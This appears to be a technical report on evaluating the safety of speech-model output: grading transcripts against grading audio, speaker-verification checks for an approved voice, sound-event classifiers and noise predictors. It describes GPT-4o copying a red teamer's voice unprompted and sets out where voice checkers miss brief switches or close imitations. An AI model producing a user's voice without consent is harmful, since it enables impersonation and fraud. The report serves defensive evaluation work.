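The PDF and web versions are both dated August 8, 2024. Spoken answers scored slightly less safe than written ones in the PDF and slightly safer on the web page. The scores are close in both versions, but they come from transcripts, so they can't measure how much harm the sound adds.

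Ba and colleagues' collection of 32,561 English clips is more relevant, since they recorded whether each clip was toxic because of its words or its delivery:

| Source of the toxicity | Clips |
|---|---|
| Words only | 6,953 |
| Delivery only | 6,728 |
| Both | 2,551 |
| Not toxic | 16,329 |

A perfect text grader could catch at most 59% of the toxic clips. The remaining 41% is a poor estimate of how often toxic speech has harmless words in real life, because Ba and colleagues deliberately included toxic delivery. They made many of the clips by having a language model write inoffensive sentences and a speech generator read them in suggestive or frightening voices. They also counted sarcasm and horror as toxic, though many policies would allow both. The collection does show that harmful delivery with harmless words is possible and that people can label it fairly consistently.

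In *From Failure Taxonomy to Intervention*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2026) used moderation data from real use of TikTok to compare moderation based on transcripts with moderation based on the audio itself, giving both the same contextual information. They used about 45,500 samples for a policy on sexual content, 12% of them violations, and 117,403 for a policy on violence, 8% of them violations. They measured performance with PR-AUC, which summarizes precision across all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores about the share of violations, here 0.12 and 0.08.

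| Input to the moderation model | Sexual content | Violence |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.447 | 0.559 |
| Audio, with the main model left unchanged | 0.488 | 0.562 |
| Audio, with the whole model trained | 0.554 | 0.580 |

Transcripts did far better than chance, so the developer is right that much of the evidence is in the words. Adding audio helped noticeably with sexual content, but for violence the gain was small enough to be due to chance. Some of the improvement may come from avoiding transcription errors or from the extra training. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison doesn't separate these causes from the effect of the sounds themselves. The samples were videos and live streams from a platform, where people may convey sexual content through sound more often than a voice assistant does.

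Ye and colleagues also found that a model can become better at transcription but worse at moderation. They trained two versions of their model on the same training budget, one with more transcription practice and one with more questions about sounds and their meaning. The first had a lower error rate on a multilingual transcription test (20.3% against 29.9%), but it scored lower on moderation of sexual content (0.459 against 0.565) and violence (0.517 against 0.580). Better speech recognition therefore won't necessarily solve the moderation problem.

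Scoring only the transcript misses almost all of the harm caused by sound, even if that harm is a small share of the total. This hardly matters for risks that come mainly from the words, such as instructions for a crime, but a transcript is nearly useless for detecting voice imitation.

### Adding sound tags to the transcript

Another objection is that a transcript could include tags such as "gunshot" or "child's voice". Clips A and B would then have different transcripts, and a text grader could pass one and flag the other. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the grading would work, because strong text-only models responded appropriately once the researchers stated the missing fact in words, such as "The speaker is a child".

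Wang and colleagues already knew which clips had a child's voice, though. In a test of a speech model, an audio classifier has to tag the audio. If it misses a fifth of the gunshots, the text grader will have no evidence of them. Tags are a reasonable way to pass the classifier's results to a text grader, but they don't replace the classifier.

Ordinary speech recognizers do sometimes write down non-speech sounds. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) lists applause markers and imitations of animal noises among Whisper's typical outputs for non-speech audio. Such outputs are too rare to rely on. In Barański and colleagues' experiment, "meow" made up about 0.5% of the outputs, and "thank you" was around 50 times as common.

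Evaluators may also delete useful tags by accident. Borodin and colleagues removed sound tags, such as those for music, before they counted errors, because the tags are not invented spoken words. For one recognizer, OWSM, this step hid 34 clips whose only output was a tag. The choice made sense for their question, but a safety evaluator who reused the same software would delete evidence of unwanted sounds.

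Tags also describe only the differences someone chose to label. Two clips that both have the tags "approved voice" and "no gunshot" may still differ in hiss or tone, and the grader will again treat them alike. Labels from any audio classifier have the same limit, so the evaluator has to start from the policy and choose labels that cover what it forbids.

### How OpenAI tested GPT-Live

OpenAI's tests have become more realistic since 2024. In its system card for GPT-Live, OpenAI reports two sets of evaluations it calls "voice-native". One uses recordings from consenting users, and the other uses difficult prompts that OpenAI generated from its safety policies and turned into speech. The table compares GPT-Live-1 with the model behind Advanced Voice Mode (AVM). Higher scores are better.

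| Category | AVM, real prompts | GPT-Live-1, real prompts | AVM, synthetic prompts | GPT-Live-1, synthetic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Illicit behavior | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Gore | Not reported | Not reported | 0.61 | 0.97 |

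GPT-Live-1 did better in most categories, sometimes by a wide margin. The drop in emotional reliance on real prompts was not statistically significant. The comparison probably favors the new model, because OpenAI built the real-prompt tests around cases that the older models had not handled ideally. OpenAI also warns that neither set of scores reflects how often problems occur in ordinary use.

It is unclear whether OpenAI judged the replies as text or as sound. For the real prompts, it says it would "transcribe the audio, generate the model's response, and evaluate that response for safety". This could mean that GPT-Live received only a transcript of the user's speech, or that OpenAI made the transcript for some other purpose. For the synthetic prompts, OpenAI says that the model received audio, but not whether it graded the reply as text or as sound.

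If OpenAI graded transcripts, the 0.97 score for gore covers spoken descriptions of injuries but not screams. If it graded the audio, the score might cover both, but a reader would still need to know how well the grader detects screams.

OpenAI's red teaming covered some properties of the voice. Its categories included impersonation, "child-coded voice" and "audio-specific perturbations", though the last two may refer to the user's audio rather than the model's. OpenAI says voice cloning and impersonation were among the areas where the models complied with policy by default, and that later rounds confirmed its fixes for other problems were robust. It published no counts from this work, and the card contains no test results for sound effects, background noise or music.

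## Checking that the voice is the approved one

To check whether a speech model kept to its approved voice, an evaluator has to compare the audio of each reply with recordings of that voice. The usual technique is speaker verification, in which software estimates whether two recordings come from the same speaker. Engineers developed it to check people's identities, but it also works on generated speech.

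### Three questions about a voice

Speaker verification is easy to confuse with two other kinds of voice analysis. The table shows how the results of all three would differ for a reply in which GPT-4o copied a tester's voice.

| Question | What the software needs | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the approved voice? | Recordings of the approved voice | No |
| Whose voice is it? | Recordings of each possible speaker | The tester's |
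| Is it synthetic? | A watermark, or a classifier trained on real and generated speech | Yes |

Testing whether the audio is synthetic doesn't help find a wrong voice, because everything a speech model says is synthetic. A watermark would mark both the copied voice and the approved one. Compressing the audio can also remove the watermark. In *Moshi* (2024), the research lab Kyutai tested the AudioSeal watermark on speech from its full-duplex model. On ten-second clips, the average detection score was 0.9999 with the watermark and 0.09 without it. After Kyutai compressed and decompressed the watermarked clips with Moshi's audio codec, the score was 0.08, so a missing watermark does not prove that a person was speaking.

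To find out whose voice a deviating reply used, an evaluator should first compare it with the user's speech from the same conversation, since that is the voice GPT-4o copied. But identifying strangers raises privacy concerns. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse requests to identify someone by voice, which raised its score on requests it should refuse from 0.83 to 0.98.

### From sound to a similarity score

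A typical voice check has five steps:

1. Record the approved voice and compute a speaker embedding from it, which serves as the reference.
2. Cut the model's reply into windows of a few seconds.
3. Compute a speaker embedding for each window.
4. Measure how similar each embedding is to the reference.
5. Flag any window whose similarity is below a threshold.

A speaker embedding is a list of numbers that a program called an encoder computes from a recording. The encoder is designed to give recordings of the same voice similar embeddings. *ECAPA-TDNN* (Desplanques, Thienpondt and Demuynck, 2020) describes a widely used encoder. This encoder takes a 25-millisecond slice of sound every 10 milliseconds and represents each slice, or frame, by 80 numbers that summarize its mix of frequencies. Layers of a neural network then combine each frame with its neighbors and with averages over the whole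 recording.

Recordings differ in length, but embeddings must all have the same length to be comparable. The encoder therefore summarizes each of the network's features over time. If h(t,c) is the value of feature c in frame t, and α(t,c) is the weight the network gives that value, the summary consists of a weighted mean and a weighted standard deviation:

μ(c) = Σₜ α(t,c) × h(t,c)

σ(c) = √(Σₜ α(t,c) × h(t,c)² − μ(c)²)

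Each feature has its own weights because some properties of a voice are clearest in vowels and others in consonants. The weights for each feature add up to 1 over the recording. A final layer reduces the means and standard deviations to the 192 numbers that make up the embedding.

Desplanques and colleagues trained the network to tell which of 5,994 people was speaking in two-second clips. They also trained it on copies of the recordings with added noise, echo, compression or a changed tempo, so that it would learn to ignore these changes. The trained network can also produce embeddings for new voices, so a developer doesn't need to retrain it for each approved voice.

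The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers in a and b, and ‖a‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in a. The result is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

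Suppose embeddings had only three numbers and the reference for the approved voice was (2, 1, 2). Its length is √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3. The embeddings of the three windows below also have length 3, so each one's cosine with the reference is their dot product divided by 9. The threshold is 0.4.

| Window | Embedding | Sum of products | Cosine similarity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 seconds | (2, 2, 1) | 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 | 0.89 | Pass |
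| 2–4 seconds | (2, −2, 1) | 4 − 2 + 2 = 4 | 0.44 | Pass |
| 4–6 seconds | (2, 1, −2) | 4 + 1 − 4 = 1 | 0.11 | Flag |

With a threshold of 0.5, the checker would also have flagged the middle window.

Real recordings of the same voice often have similarity scores well below 1. *PersonaPlex* (Roy, Raiman and colleagues, 2026) describes a full-duplex model that copies the voice in a short sample. The average similarity between the sample and the model's speech was 0.57, and 0.65 in the released version. Four other models, which could not copy the sample's voice, scored between 0.00 and 0.10.

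The scale also depends on the encoder. *A Novel Automatic Framework for Speaker Drift Detection in Synthesized Speech* (Huang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used Wav2Vec2, a general speech encoder, and set the threshold at 0.90. Even clips that changed from one speaker to another scored at least 0.80. PersonaPlex's 0.65 would look like a complete failure on that scale, so an evaluator has to set the threshold using the actual approved voice and the same encoder that will be used for the check.

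### Equal error rate

A voice checker can miss a wrong voice or falsely flag the approved one. Raising the similarity threshold reduces misses but increases false flags. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the share of wrong-voice clips missed equals the share of approved-voice clips falsely flagged.

A perfect system has an equal error rate of 0%, and random guessing gives 50% (*Input Representation, Not Model Size or Pretraining Scale, Shapes Speaker Verification Robustness*, 2026). The larger version of ECAPA-TDNN scored 0.87% on VoxCeleb1, a standard collection of celebrity speech, and 2.12% on a harder set of comparisons. At a rate of 1%, a checker would wrongly flag 10 of 1,000 approved-voice clips and wrongly pass 10 of 1,000 clips in other voices.

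The equal error rate is useful for comparing encoders, but a developer doesn't have to use the threshold that produces it. Results on celebrity voices also may not apply to a speech model, whose mistakes may include closely copying the user's voice.

### Why short windows are less reliable

*Recursive Attentive Pooling for Extracting Speaker Embeddings from Multi-Speaker Recordings* (2024) includes a test in which the researchers cut both recordings in each comparison to the same length:

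| Length of each recording | Equal error rate |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 16.41% |
| 2 seconds | 5.18% |
| 3 seconds | 2.67% |
| 5 seconds | 1.39% |
| 10 seconds | 1.20% |

The result for one second is probably too pessimistic for checking an approved voice, since the developer can use a long reference recording. In *DAME* (2026), a version of ECAPA-TDNN had an equal error rate of 1.08% on full recordings and 4.84% with a five-second reference and a one-second test clip. The paper's training method reduced the error for another encoder, ResNet34, from 4.33% to 3.29% on the same task.

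One reason for the loss is that a short clip contains fewer different speech sounds. If a voice is distinctive mainly in certain vowels, a one-second window may contain none of them. *PhiNet* (2026), a study of how individual speech sounds contribute to verification, found that training on two-second samples gave the best results on two-second tests. The encoder in *ReDimNet2+* (2026) was trained first on windows of two to three seconds and later on six-second windows, to give each embedding more evidence. An evaluator should therefore check which lengths an encoder was trained on before choosing a window.

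### Stopping early or stopping wrongly

A live checker cannot wait for the whole reply. With three-second windows, the user may hear about three seconds of a copied voice before the first reliable result. One-second windows give a result sooner but produce more errors.

False flags also accumulate over a conversation. Suppose the model speaks for five minutes, and the checker splits the speech into 100 three-second windows and has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each one. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A checker that ended the conversation at the first flag would cut short most conversations of this length even when nothing was wrong.

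If the checker waited for two flags in a row, it would interrupt only about 1% of such conversations, but users would hear a copied voice for another three seconds. In practice, errors tend to cluster because the same voice and noise continue from one window to the next, so the 63% estimate is probably too high and the 1% estimate too low.

The right threshold depends on how common wrong voices are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose one reply in 10,000 is in the wrong voice, and the developer has to choose between two settings:

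| Setting | Wrong voices missed | Approved replies stopped | Missed copies per 10,000 replies | Needless stops per 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1% | 1% | 0.01 | 100 |
| Lenient | 5% | 0.1% | 0.05 | 10 |

The strict setting prevents 0.04 more copies but causes 90 more needless stops, so it is the better choice only if one missed copy is worse than 2,250 needless stops. That might be true if copied voices could be used for fraud, but probably not if the wrong voice is another preset. A false flag also does less harm if the system can restart the sentence in the approved voice instead of ending the conversation.

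Thresholds tuned for ordinary speaker verification are poorly suited to this check. Desplanques and colleagues calculated one of their scores on the assumption that only 1% of comparisons involve the same speaker, but nearly all comparisons involve the same speaker when a speech model rarely departs from its approved voice.

### How GPT-4o copied a tester's voice

OpenAI found during testing that GPT-4o sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. In a clip OpenAI published in August 2024, the model shouts "No!" and then continues the sentence in a voice similar to that of the red teamer it was talking to. OpenAI described such cases as rare but gave no rate.

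OpenAI found that some cases of voice copying correlated with short, often inaudible messages from the user. These messages often came from users who were in noisy places, such as a car where they were using the model hands-free, or who needed to cough. OpenAI also said that live voice conversations have more turns than text conversations, and that more of those turns are cut off or malformed. The correlation does not establish that the faint messages caused the copying.

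OpenAI put a sample of the chosen preset voice in GPT-4o's system message and trained the model to answer in that voice. In PersonaPlex, Roy and colleagues similarly placed a voice sample in the audio channel that the model uses for its own speech, and the model continued in the same voice. A model that can continue a voice from a sample may sometimes continue the wrong one, especially if an unclear message makes it hard to tell whose turn it is. This is a plausible mechanism, but OpenAI did not say whether it was the cause.

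#### The classifier and its results

Besides training GPT-4o to use the preset voices, OpenAI built a standalone streaming classifier, the live check that cut off replies in the wrong voice. OpenAI reported these results "over a conversation":

| Language | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96 | 1.0 |
| Other languages | 0.95 | 1.0 |

About 4 in 100 of the classifier's flags were wrong in English and 5 in 100 in other languages, and it missed none of the deviations that OpenAI counted. A larger share of flags would be wrong in ordinary use if deviations were rarer there than in the test.

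The test included speech in other preset voices, clips in which the model had used a voice from the prompt, and human recordings. OpenAI did not report separate results for each group. Other presets may be easy to detect because they are designed to sound different, but a copy of a user's voice is probably much harder to detect if the user sounds like the approved preset. If the test was made up mostly of other presets, recall could be high even if many copies of users' voices were missed.

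The figures for other languages came from a sample across roughly the 20 most widely spoken languages, and OpenAI warned that the classifier would not perform equally well in all of them. Recordings from its red teamers had already shown such differences. A difference of 0.01 in precision seems too small to explain the needless disconnections that OpenAI acknowledged in languages other than English. Some languages may have had much worse results than the average, or the test may have contained a smaller share of normal conversations than real use does.

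#### What OpenAI did not publish

OpenAI concluded that the remaining risk of unauthorized voice generation was "minimal". Several missing details make that hard to check:

- It did not publish the number of samples. Finding every deviation in a set of 30 would be much weaker evidence than finding every one in a set of 3,000.
- It did not publish the threshold or the length of audio the classifier needed, so readers cannot tell how much of a copied voice a user would hear before the system stopped it.
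- It said the system caught 100% of "meaningful deviations" but did not define "meaningful". If the term excluded brief or subtle changes, the perfect recall does not apply to them.

The results are good evidence that the classifier could catch clear changes of voice, but weak evidence about brief changes and close copies. The PDF version of the system card has the same table but omits the notes about inaudible messages and the 20 languages.

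For GPT-Live, OpenAI remastered ChatGPT's nine preset voices. The GPT-Live System Card gives no precision or recall figures for a voice classifier, so it is unclear whether the check has improved since 2024.

### Copying and drift in other models

Kyutai tested for the same kind of copying in Moshi. It generated 100 hours of conversation between Moshi and a second synthetic speaker, then used embeddings from WavLM, another encoder, to compare each of Moshi's later speech segments with the first segment from each speaker. Moshi's voice was closer to its own first segment in 10,249 cases (98.7%) and closer to the other speaker's in 133 (1.3%).

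Those 133 segments are not necessarily copies. Speaker encoders make mistakes at about that rate even on good recordings, and *Moshi* does not say whether anyone listened to the segments. The test could also miss a change to a third voice, because it would count the segment as correct if that voice was slightly closer to Moshi's own than to the other speaker's. An evaluator can avoid this problem by also requiring a minimum similarity to the approved voice.

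Kyutai also checked for voice drift, a gradual change in the voice over time, and found no sign of it. The share of segments closer to Moshi's own voice was 98.4% at 20–25 seconds and 99.3% at 40–45 seconds. Kyutai attributes this to training with a single consistent voice. But 45 seconds is short for a conversation, and the test did not specifically include the coughs and faint messages that OpenAI had linked to copying.

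A wrong voice can also come from the training data. Kyutai tested whether Moshi would exactly repeat the 16-second segment that occurred most often in its training audio. An early version reproduced the segment in up to 0.19% of unprompted generations, and almost always when given its first three seconds. After Kyutai removed duplicates from the training data, it found no repetitions in 100,000 generations. Comparing replies with the approved voice could detect this kind of copying, which a comparison with only the user's voice would miss.

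#### Measuring drift

*A Comprehensive Objective Evaluation of Modern Text-to-Speech for Turkish* (2026) measures voice drift in long recordings by cutting them into two-second pieces and measuring the speaker similarity of each. It then calculates how much the score varies, its trend over time and the difference between the first and last pieces. A trend can reveal slow drift even if no single piece falls below the threshold.

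The standard deviation of the similarity scores was only about 0.02 to 0.03, so a sudden drop of 0.1 would stand out. Chatterbox was one of the less stable systems, but Roy and colleagues chose it to generate PersonaPlex's training dialogues because they found it more consistent than the alternative they had used. The two groups used it for different tasks and languages, and consistency in one language may not carry over to another.

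*SceneTTS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for dubbing drama, uses all of a character's lines to find the character's usual voice. It groups lines with similar voice embeddings, takes the center of the largest group as the reference and measures how far each line's embedding is from it. This works without a recording of the intended voice, but it tests only consistency. If a model used the wrong voice for an entire conversation, that voice would become the reference. An evaluator checking for an approved voice should use a fixed reference instead.

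Drift within a single sentence is harder to detect. Huang and colleagues built 128 test clips of three speech segments each. Half the clips kept the same speaker throughout, and the rest changed speakers, either abruptly or through a gradual cross-fade. They measured the similarity between neighboring segments and flagged a clip if either of the two scores was below 0.90.

This simple rule had an F1 score of 0.62. F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

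F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Half the clips were positive, so flagging every clip would have given a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67, slightly better than the rule's F1. Some clips with a single speaker had similarity scores as low as 0.77, lower than any clip with a change. When the researchers gave the same scores to GPT-4o as text and asked it to decide, F1 rose to 0.91. They list a threshold of 0.96 for GPT-4o, so some of the gain may come from a stricter cutoff.

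The result is evidence against poorly chosen thresholds more than against speaker verification in general. Wav2Vec2 is not specifically a speaker encoder, and a cross-fade briefly plays two voices at once, which may not resemble real drift.

### Hard cases

#### A cold or strong emotion

A checker may flag the approved voice as a different one when the voice sounds unusual. A speech model might sound as if it has a blocked nose or a hoarse throat, either because it is playing a character or because of a glitch. Shouting, crying and whispering can also change a voice a great deal.

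Huang and colleagues included clips of the same speaker with small changes in pitch, speed or background noise, such as a 5% increase in speed or quiet noise at −30 decibels. These examples are much milder than a shout or a heavy cold. ECAPA-TDNN was trained with noise and altered tempo, but not specifically with shouting or heavy colds.

An evaluator can test a voice checker by having the model speak in the approved voice while whispering, shouting, laughing and sounding hoarse. After listeners confirm that each clip is still the same voice, the evaluator can calculate the false-positive rate for each style. A single average over all styles could hide that a checker works well on calm speech but stops every excited reply. Lowering the similarity threshold would reduce these errors but also make the checker more likely to miss imitations.

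#### A close imitation

In *SpeakerSleuth*, Lee, Pyo and colleagues (2026) tested how well encoders detect a change to a similar voice. They took 606 dialogues, each with five turns by the same speaker, and made two altered versions of each. In one, they converted a turn to a voice of the opposite gender, and in the other, to the most similar voice they could find in their collection. The conversion kept the words and rhythm.

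In one method, they compared each turn with a reference recording of the speaker and flagged the dialogue if any turn scored below 0.4:

| Encoder | Unaltered dialogues flagged | Opposite-gender changes flagged | Similar-voice changes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECAPA-TDNN | 91.5% | 95.5% | 94.5% |
| WavLM | 20.7% | 32.2% | 32.6% |

ECAPA-TDNN flagged almost every unaltered dialogue, so its high detection rates are weak evidence that it can recognize a changed voice. One reason for the false flags is that each dialogue had five chances to be flagged. If the errors were independent, a false-flag rate of 39% per turn would be enough to flag 91.5% of the unaltered dialogues. WavLM missed about two-thirds of the voice changes, even when the gender changed.

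The encoders did much better when the task was only to pick the best match from three versions of a turn. ECAPA-TDNN was right 91% of the time using the reference recording and 99% using the speaker's other turns. The embeddings therefore contained useful information about the voices, but applying a fixed threshold of 0.4 was a poor way to use it. Several good recordings of the approved voice may make a better reference than one.

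These results are probably worse than a developer would get with a clean preset voice, because some of the dialogues came from television shows and business meetings. But Lee and colleagues chose similar voices from an existing collection, and a deliberate imitation could be closer to the approved voice. If an imitation's embedding is as close to the reference as the approved voice's normally is, no threshold can separate the two. The evaluator then needs other evidence, such as a comparison with the person the model may have copied or the judgment of people who know the voice.

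#### A switch lasting half a second

A brief change of voice can disappear in a longer window. As a rough illustration, suppose the encoder simply averages the embeddings of the two voices according to how long each one speaks. Suppose also that the approved voice matches its reference perfectly and the other voice has a similarity of 0 to it. If the other voice speaks for half a second within the window, the similarity to the reference is:

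| Length of window | Share in the other voice | Similarity to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 17% | 0.98 |
| 2 seconds | 25% | 0.95 |
| 1 second | 50% | 0.71 |

A three-second window would barely show the change. A one-second window would show it more clearly but would also flag more ordinary speech by mistake. Real encoders don't take a simple average, so the exact numbers will differ, but mixed voices do raise error rates in practice. *Recursive Attentive Pooling for Extracting Speaker Embeddings from Multi-Speaker Recordings* reports that the equal error rate for three-second clips rose from 2.67% to 9.77% when one of the two recordings being compared contained more than one speaker.

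Shortening the windows further soon stops helping. *SceneTTS-Bench* discards lines shorter than half a second before scoring voices. This rule is sensible for dubbing, but in a safety test it would leave very short outbursts unchecked. An evaluator can instead scan recordings with overlapping one-second windows and send the lowest-scoring windows to a listener. To estimate how many brief changes the scan misses, the evaluator can insert half-second pieces of other voices into recordings of the approved voice and count how many go undetected.

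## Detecting sound effects, music and noise

A reply can pass a voice check and still contain a forbidden sound, because a gunshot or a burst of music can leave the speaking voice unchanged. An evaluator can find such sounds with a sound-event classifier, a program that scores a recording for each sound on a fixed list. Noise and digital glitches usually need another tool, because they damage the speech instead of adding a recognizable event.

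### How a sound-event classifier works

A digital recording is a series of numbers, often 16,000 or more per second, that trace the sound wave. Most classifiers first turn these numbers into a spectrogram by cutting the recording into short overlapping slices and measuring how much energy each slice has at each frequency. The result is like a picture, with time from left to right and frequency from bottom to top. A gunshot appears as a sudden column across almost all frequencies, an electrical hum as a thin horizontal line, and a siren as a line that rises and falls. Some encoders, including WavLM, instead learn their own features directly from the waveform.

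A pretrained encoder then turns the spectrogram or waveform into an embedding, much as a speaker encoder does for voices. A small network called the head converts the embedding into one raw score per label. With a reused encoder, training the head takes far fewer labeled examples of screams and gunshots than training a whole network would.

The last step converts each raw score z into a probability:

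p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Each label gets its own probability, and the probabilities don't have to add up to 1. Many other classifiers choose a single best label by making all the labels share a total of 1. That works badly for a reply that contains both speech and a gunshot:

| Label | Raw score | Independent probability | Probability if labels share a total of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 3 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
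| Gunshot | 2 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Music | −4 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

With a threshold of 0.5, a detector that gives each sound an independent probability flags the gunshot. If the sounds share a total probability instead, the speech lowers the gunshot's probability below the threshold, even though the evidence for the gunshot is the same.

### Tagging a clip and locating a sound

A classifier can tag a whole clip ("contains a gunshot") or locate the sound in time ("gunshot from 4.0 to 4.5 seconds"). To locate a sound, it computes a probability for each short frame of the recording. It can also combine these probabilities to tag the whole clip, and how it combines them matters a lot for short sounds.

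Suppose a gunshot lasts half a second. The classifier gives each frame of the gunshot a probability of 0.95 and every other frame 0.02. If it averages over the clip, the result depends on how much ordinary speech surrounds the shot:

| Length of clip | Average probability | Flagged at 0.5? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 0.95 | Yes |
| 1 second | 0.49 | No |
| 10 seconds | 0.07 | No |
| 30 seconds | 0.04 | No |

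Taking the highest frame probability instead would give 0.95 for all four clips. But false flags then accumulate much faster than they do in a voice check, because a 30-second clip split into 20-millisecond frames has 1,500 chances for one. Requiring several high-probability frames in a row removes most of these errors, but the classifier will then miss very short clicks.

Locating the sound also helps human reviewers. A listener can check a half-second gunshot in a few seconds if the software gives its time, but may have to play an entire ten-minute conversation to find it if the software only tags the recording as containing a gunshot.

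### SoundGuard

SoundGuard is the part of AudioGuard that analyzes the sound itself. Kang and colleagues built it from ECAPA-TDNN, the speaker encoder used in many voice checks. They generally left the encoder unchanged (frozen) and trained a small head to give each voice and sound label a probability.

They trained the head with binary cross-entropy, a measure of error that treats every label as a separate yes-or-no question:

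loss = −Σₖ [yₖ × log(sₖ) + (1 − yₖ) × log(1 − sₖ)]

Here yₖ is 1 if the clip contains sound or voice k and 0 otherwise, and sₖ is SoundGuard's probability for that label. If a clip contains a gunshot, a probability of 0.9 for that label adds 0.11 to the loss, while 0.1 adds 2.30. Training adjusts the head to reduce the total loss.

The training data included sound effects alone, speech mixed with sound effects, and speech in particular voices, such as a child's. The mixtures matter for testing a speech model because a gunshot in a reply will often overlap with words.

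ECAPA-TDNN is a surprising choice for detecting background sounds because Desplanques and colleagues trained it to recognize speakers despite added noise. Its embeddings could easily lose the information needed to detect those sounds, but SoundGuard's results suggest that they keep enough of it, at least for the sounds tested.

#### Accuracy on sound alone

Kang and colleagues compared SoundGuard with general audio-language models on three parts of AudioSafetyBench. One part contains speech, another contains harmful sounds without speech, and the third contains realistic attacks made with voice-generation software from ElevenLabs. The table gives the share of clips for which each system's verdict on the voice or sound was correct:

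| Part of the test | SoundGuard | Gemini 3 | GPT-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 0.832 | 0.357 | 0.289 |
| Non-speech sounds | 0.875 | 0.573 | 0.452 |
| ElevenLabs attacks | 0.790 | 0.732 | 0.400 |

The paper is inconsistent about some of these figures. SoundGuard's accuracy on non-speech sounds is 0.815 in the text but 0.875 in the table. The main comparison of complete systems also counts only the sound label for these clips, but it gives different scores for Gemini 3 (0.749) and GPT-Audio (0.720). SoundGuard's lead over Gemini 3 on non-speech sounds could therefore be as small as 0.07 or as large as 0.30.

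The ElevenLabs figure has a similar problem. AudioGuard as a whole scores 0.890 on those attacks, which should be impossible if the sound verdict alone is right only 79% of the time, because a verdict counts as correct only if both the sound and the content are right.

The prompt for the general models also put them at a disadvantage. It covered the speaker's identity and a content category, such as violence or weapons, but not sound events, so a model that recognized a car crash had no suitable label for it. The results are good evidence that SoundGuard outperforms general models given this prompt, but Gemini 3 might do much better if asked directly about crashes and screams.

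The non-speech part of the test consists of harmful sounds, so its accuracy figure is closer to recall than to a false-positive rate. An evaluator would still need to run SoundGuard on many ordinary replies to learn how often it mistakes a slammed door or a loud consonant for a gunshot.

The harmful sounds came from public sources and sound-effect libraries. A scream or explosion generated by a speech model may lack the sharp onset or echo of a recording, so SoundGuard could be less accurate on generated sounds. To check this, an evaluator could ask the speech model for sound effects, have listeners label the clips and test SoundGuard on them.

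#### A larger encoder

Kang and colleagues also replaced ECAPA-TDNN with WavLM-Large and measured the accuracy of the complete AudioGuard system:

| Encoder | Speech | Non-speech sounds | ElevenLabs attacks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECAPA-TDNN | 0.832 | 0.876 | 0.890 | 0.866 |
| WavLM-Large | 0.853 | 0.863 | 0.845 | 0.854 |

WavLM-Large did better than ECAPA-TDNN on speech but slightly worse on non-speech sounds. The non-speech difference is only 13 clips in 1,000, so it is weak evidence that ECAPA-TDNN is better for gunshots and screams. Both are speech encoders. The comparison did not include an encoder trained on a wide range of everyday sounds, which would be a more natural choice for sound events.

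### Music

OpenAI published no precision, recall or false-positive rate for the filters that block music in GPT-4o's output. The system card lists copyrighted content among the risks whose safeguards were new or still in development, and OpenAI said it intended to track how well the measures worked.

Blocking all music is easier than finding copyright violations. A classifier can recognize music from its general sound, but to show that a tune copies a particular recording or song, the developer also needs something to compare it with. A filter that blocks all music would block original tunes too, and it might confuse chanting, exaggerated intonation or a rhyme read rhythmically with music. A useful test would include singing, instrumental music under speech, and lively speech without music, with separate results for each. SoundGuard can't be used for this because it has no label for music.

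### Noise and glitches

To check for hiss, distortion and glitches, evaluators often use software that predicts how people would rate the speech. In a typical listening test, people rate clips from 1 to 5, and the average is the mean opinion score (MOS). A MOS predictor is trained on listeners' scores to estimate this average from the sound alone. Common predictors include UTMOS, NISQA and DNSMOS.

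A predictor doesn't need a label for every kind of fault, since listeners may lower their ratings for any of them. But the score doesn't identify the fault, so a 2.5 could mean hiss, a metallic voice or an odd rhythm. De Seyssel and Dhekane treat signal fidelity and pleasantness as separate aspects of speech, and a single rating can mix them. *Investigating Human-Model Discrepancies in Speech Quality Assessment via Acoustic and Prosodic Perturbations* (2026) similarly warns that reducing quality to one number discards information.

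#### Comparing a clip with a damaged copy

In *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards*, Asonitis, Zuluaga Gomez and colleagues (2026) altered 500 clean clips and measured how often predictors scored the original higher than the altered copy. Guessing would give 50%.

| Change to the clip | Original scored higher |
|---|---|
| Loud noise (15 decibels below the speech) | 99.8% |
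| Quieter noise (25 decibels below the speech) | 98.3% |
| Frequencies above 3 kHz removed | 86.3% |
| Frequencies above 5 kHz removed | 77.1% |
| Pitch raised by 3 semitones | 95.0% |
| Speed changed by 25% | 85.6% |
| Speed changed by 6% | 56.6% |

Predictors are clearly sensitive to noise. But an evaluator testing a speech model usually has no clean copy of the same reply to compare it with, and has to decide from one score whether the clip is faulty. This is harder because the voice and the sentence also affect the score.

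The predictors were nearly useless for choosing between two different clean clips. On clips from four commercial speech generators, the best predictor agreed with listeners' preferences only 52.8% of the time, about as often as a rule that always chose the longer clip. People also found these comparisons difficult. So a small difference between two good scores is not evidence of an artifact, though a large drop may be.

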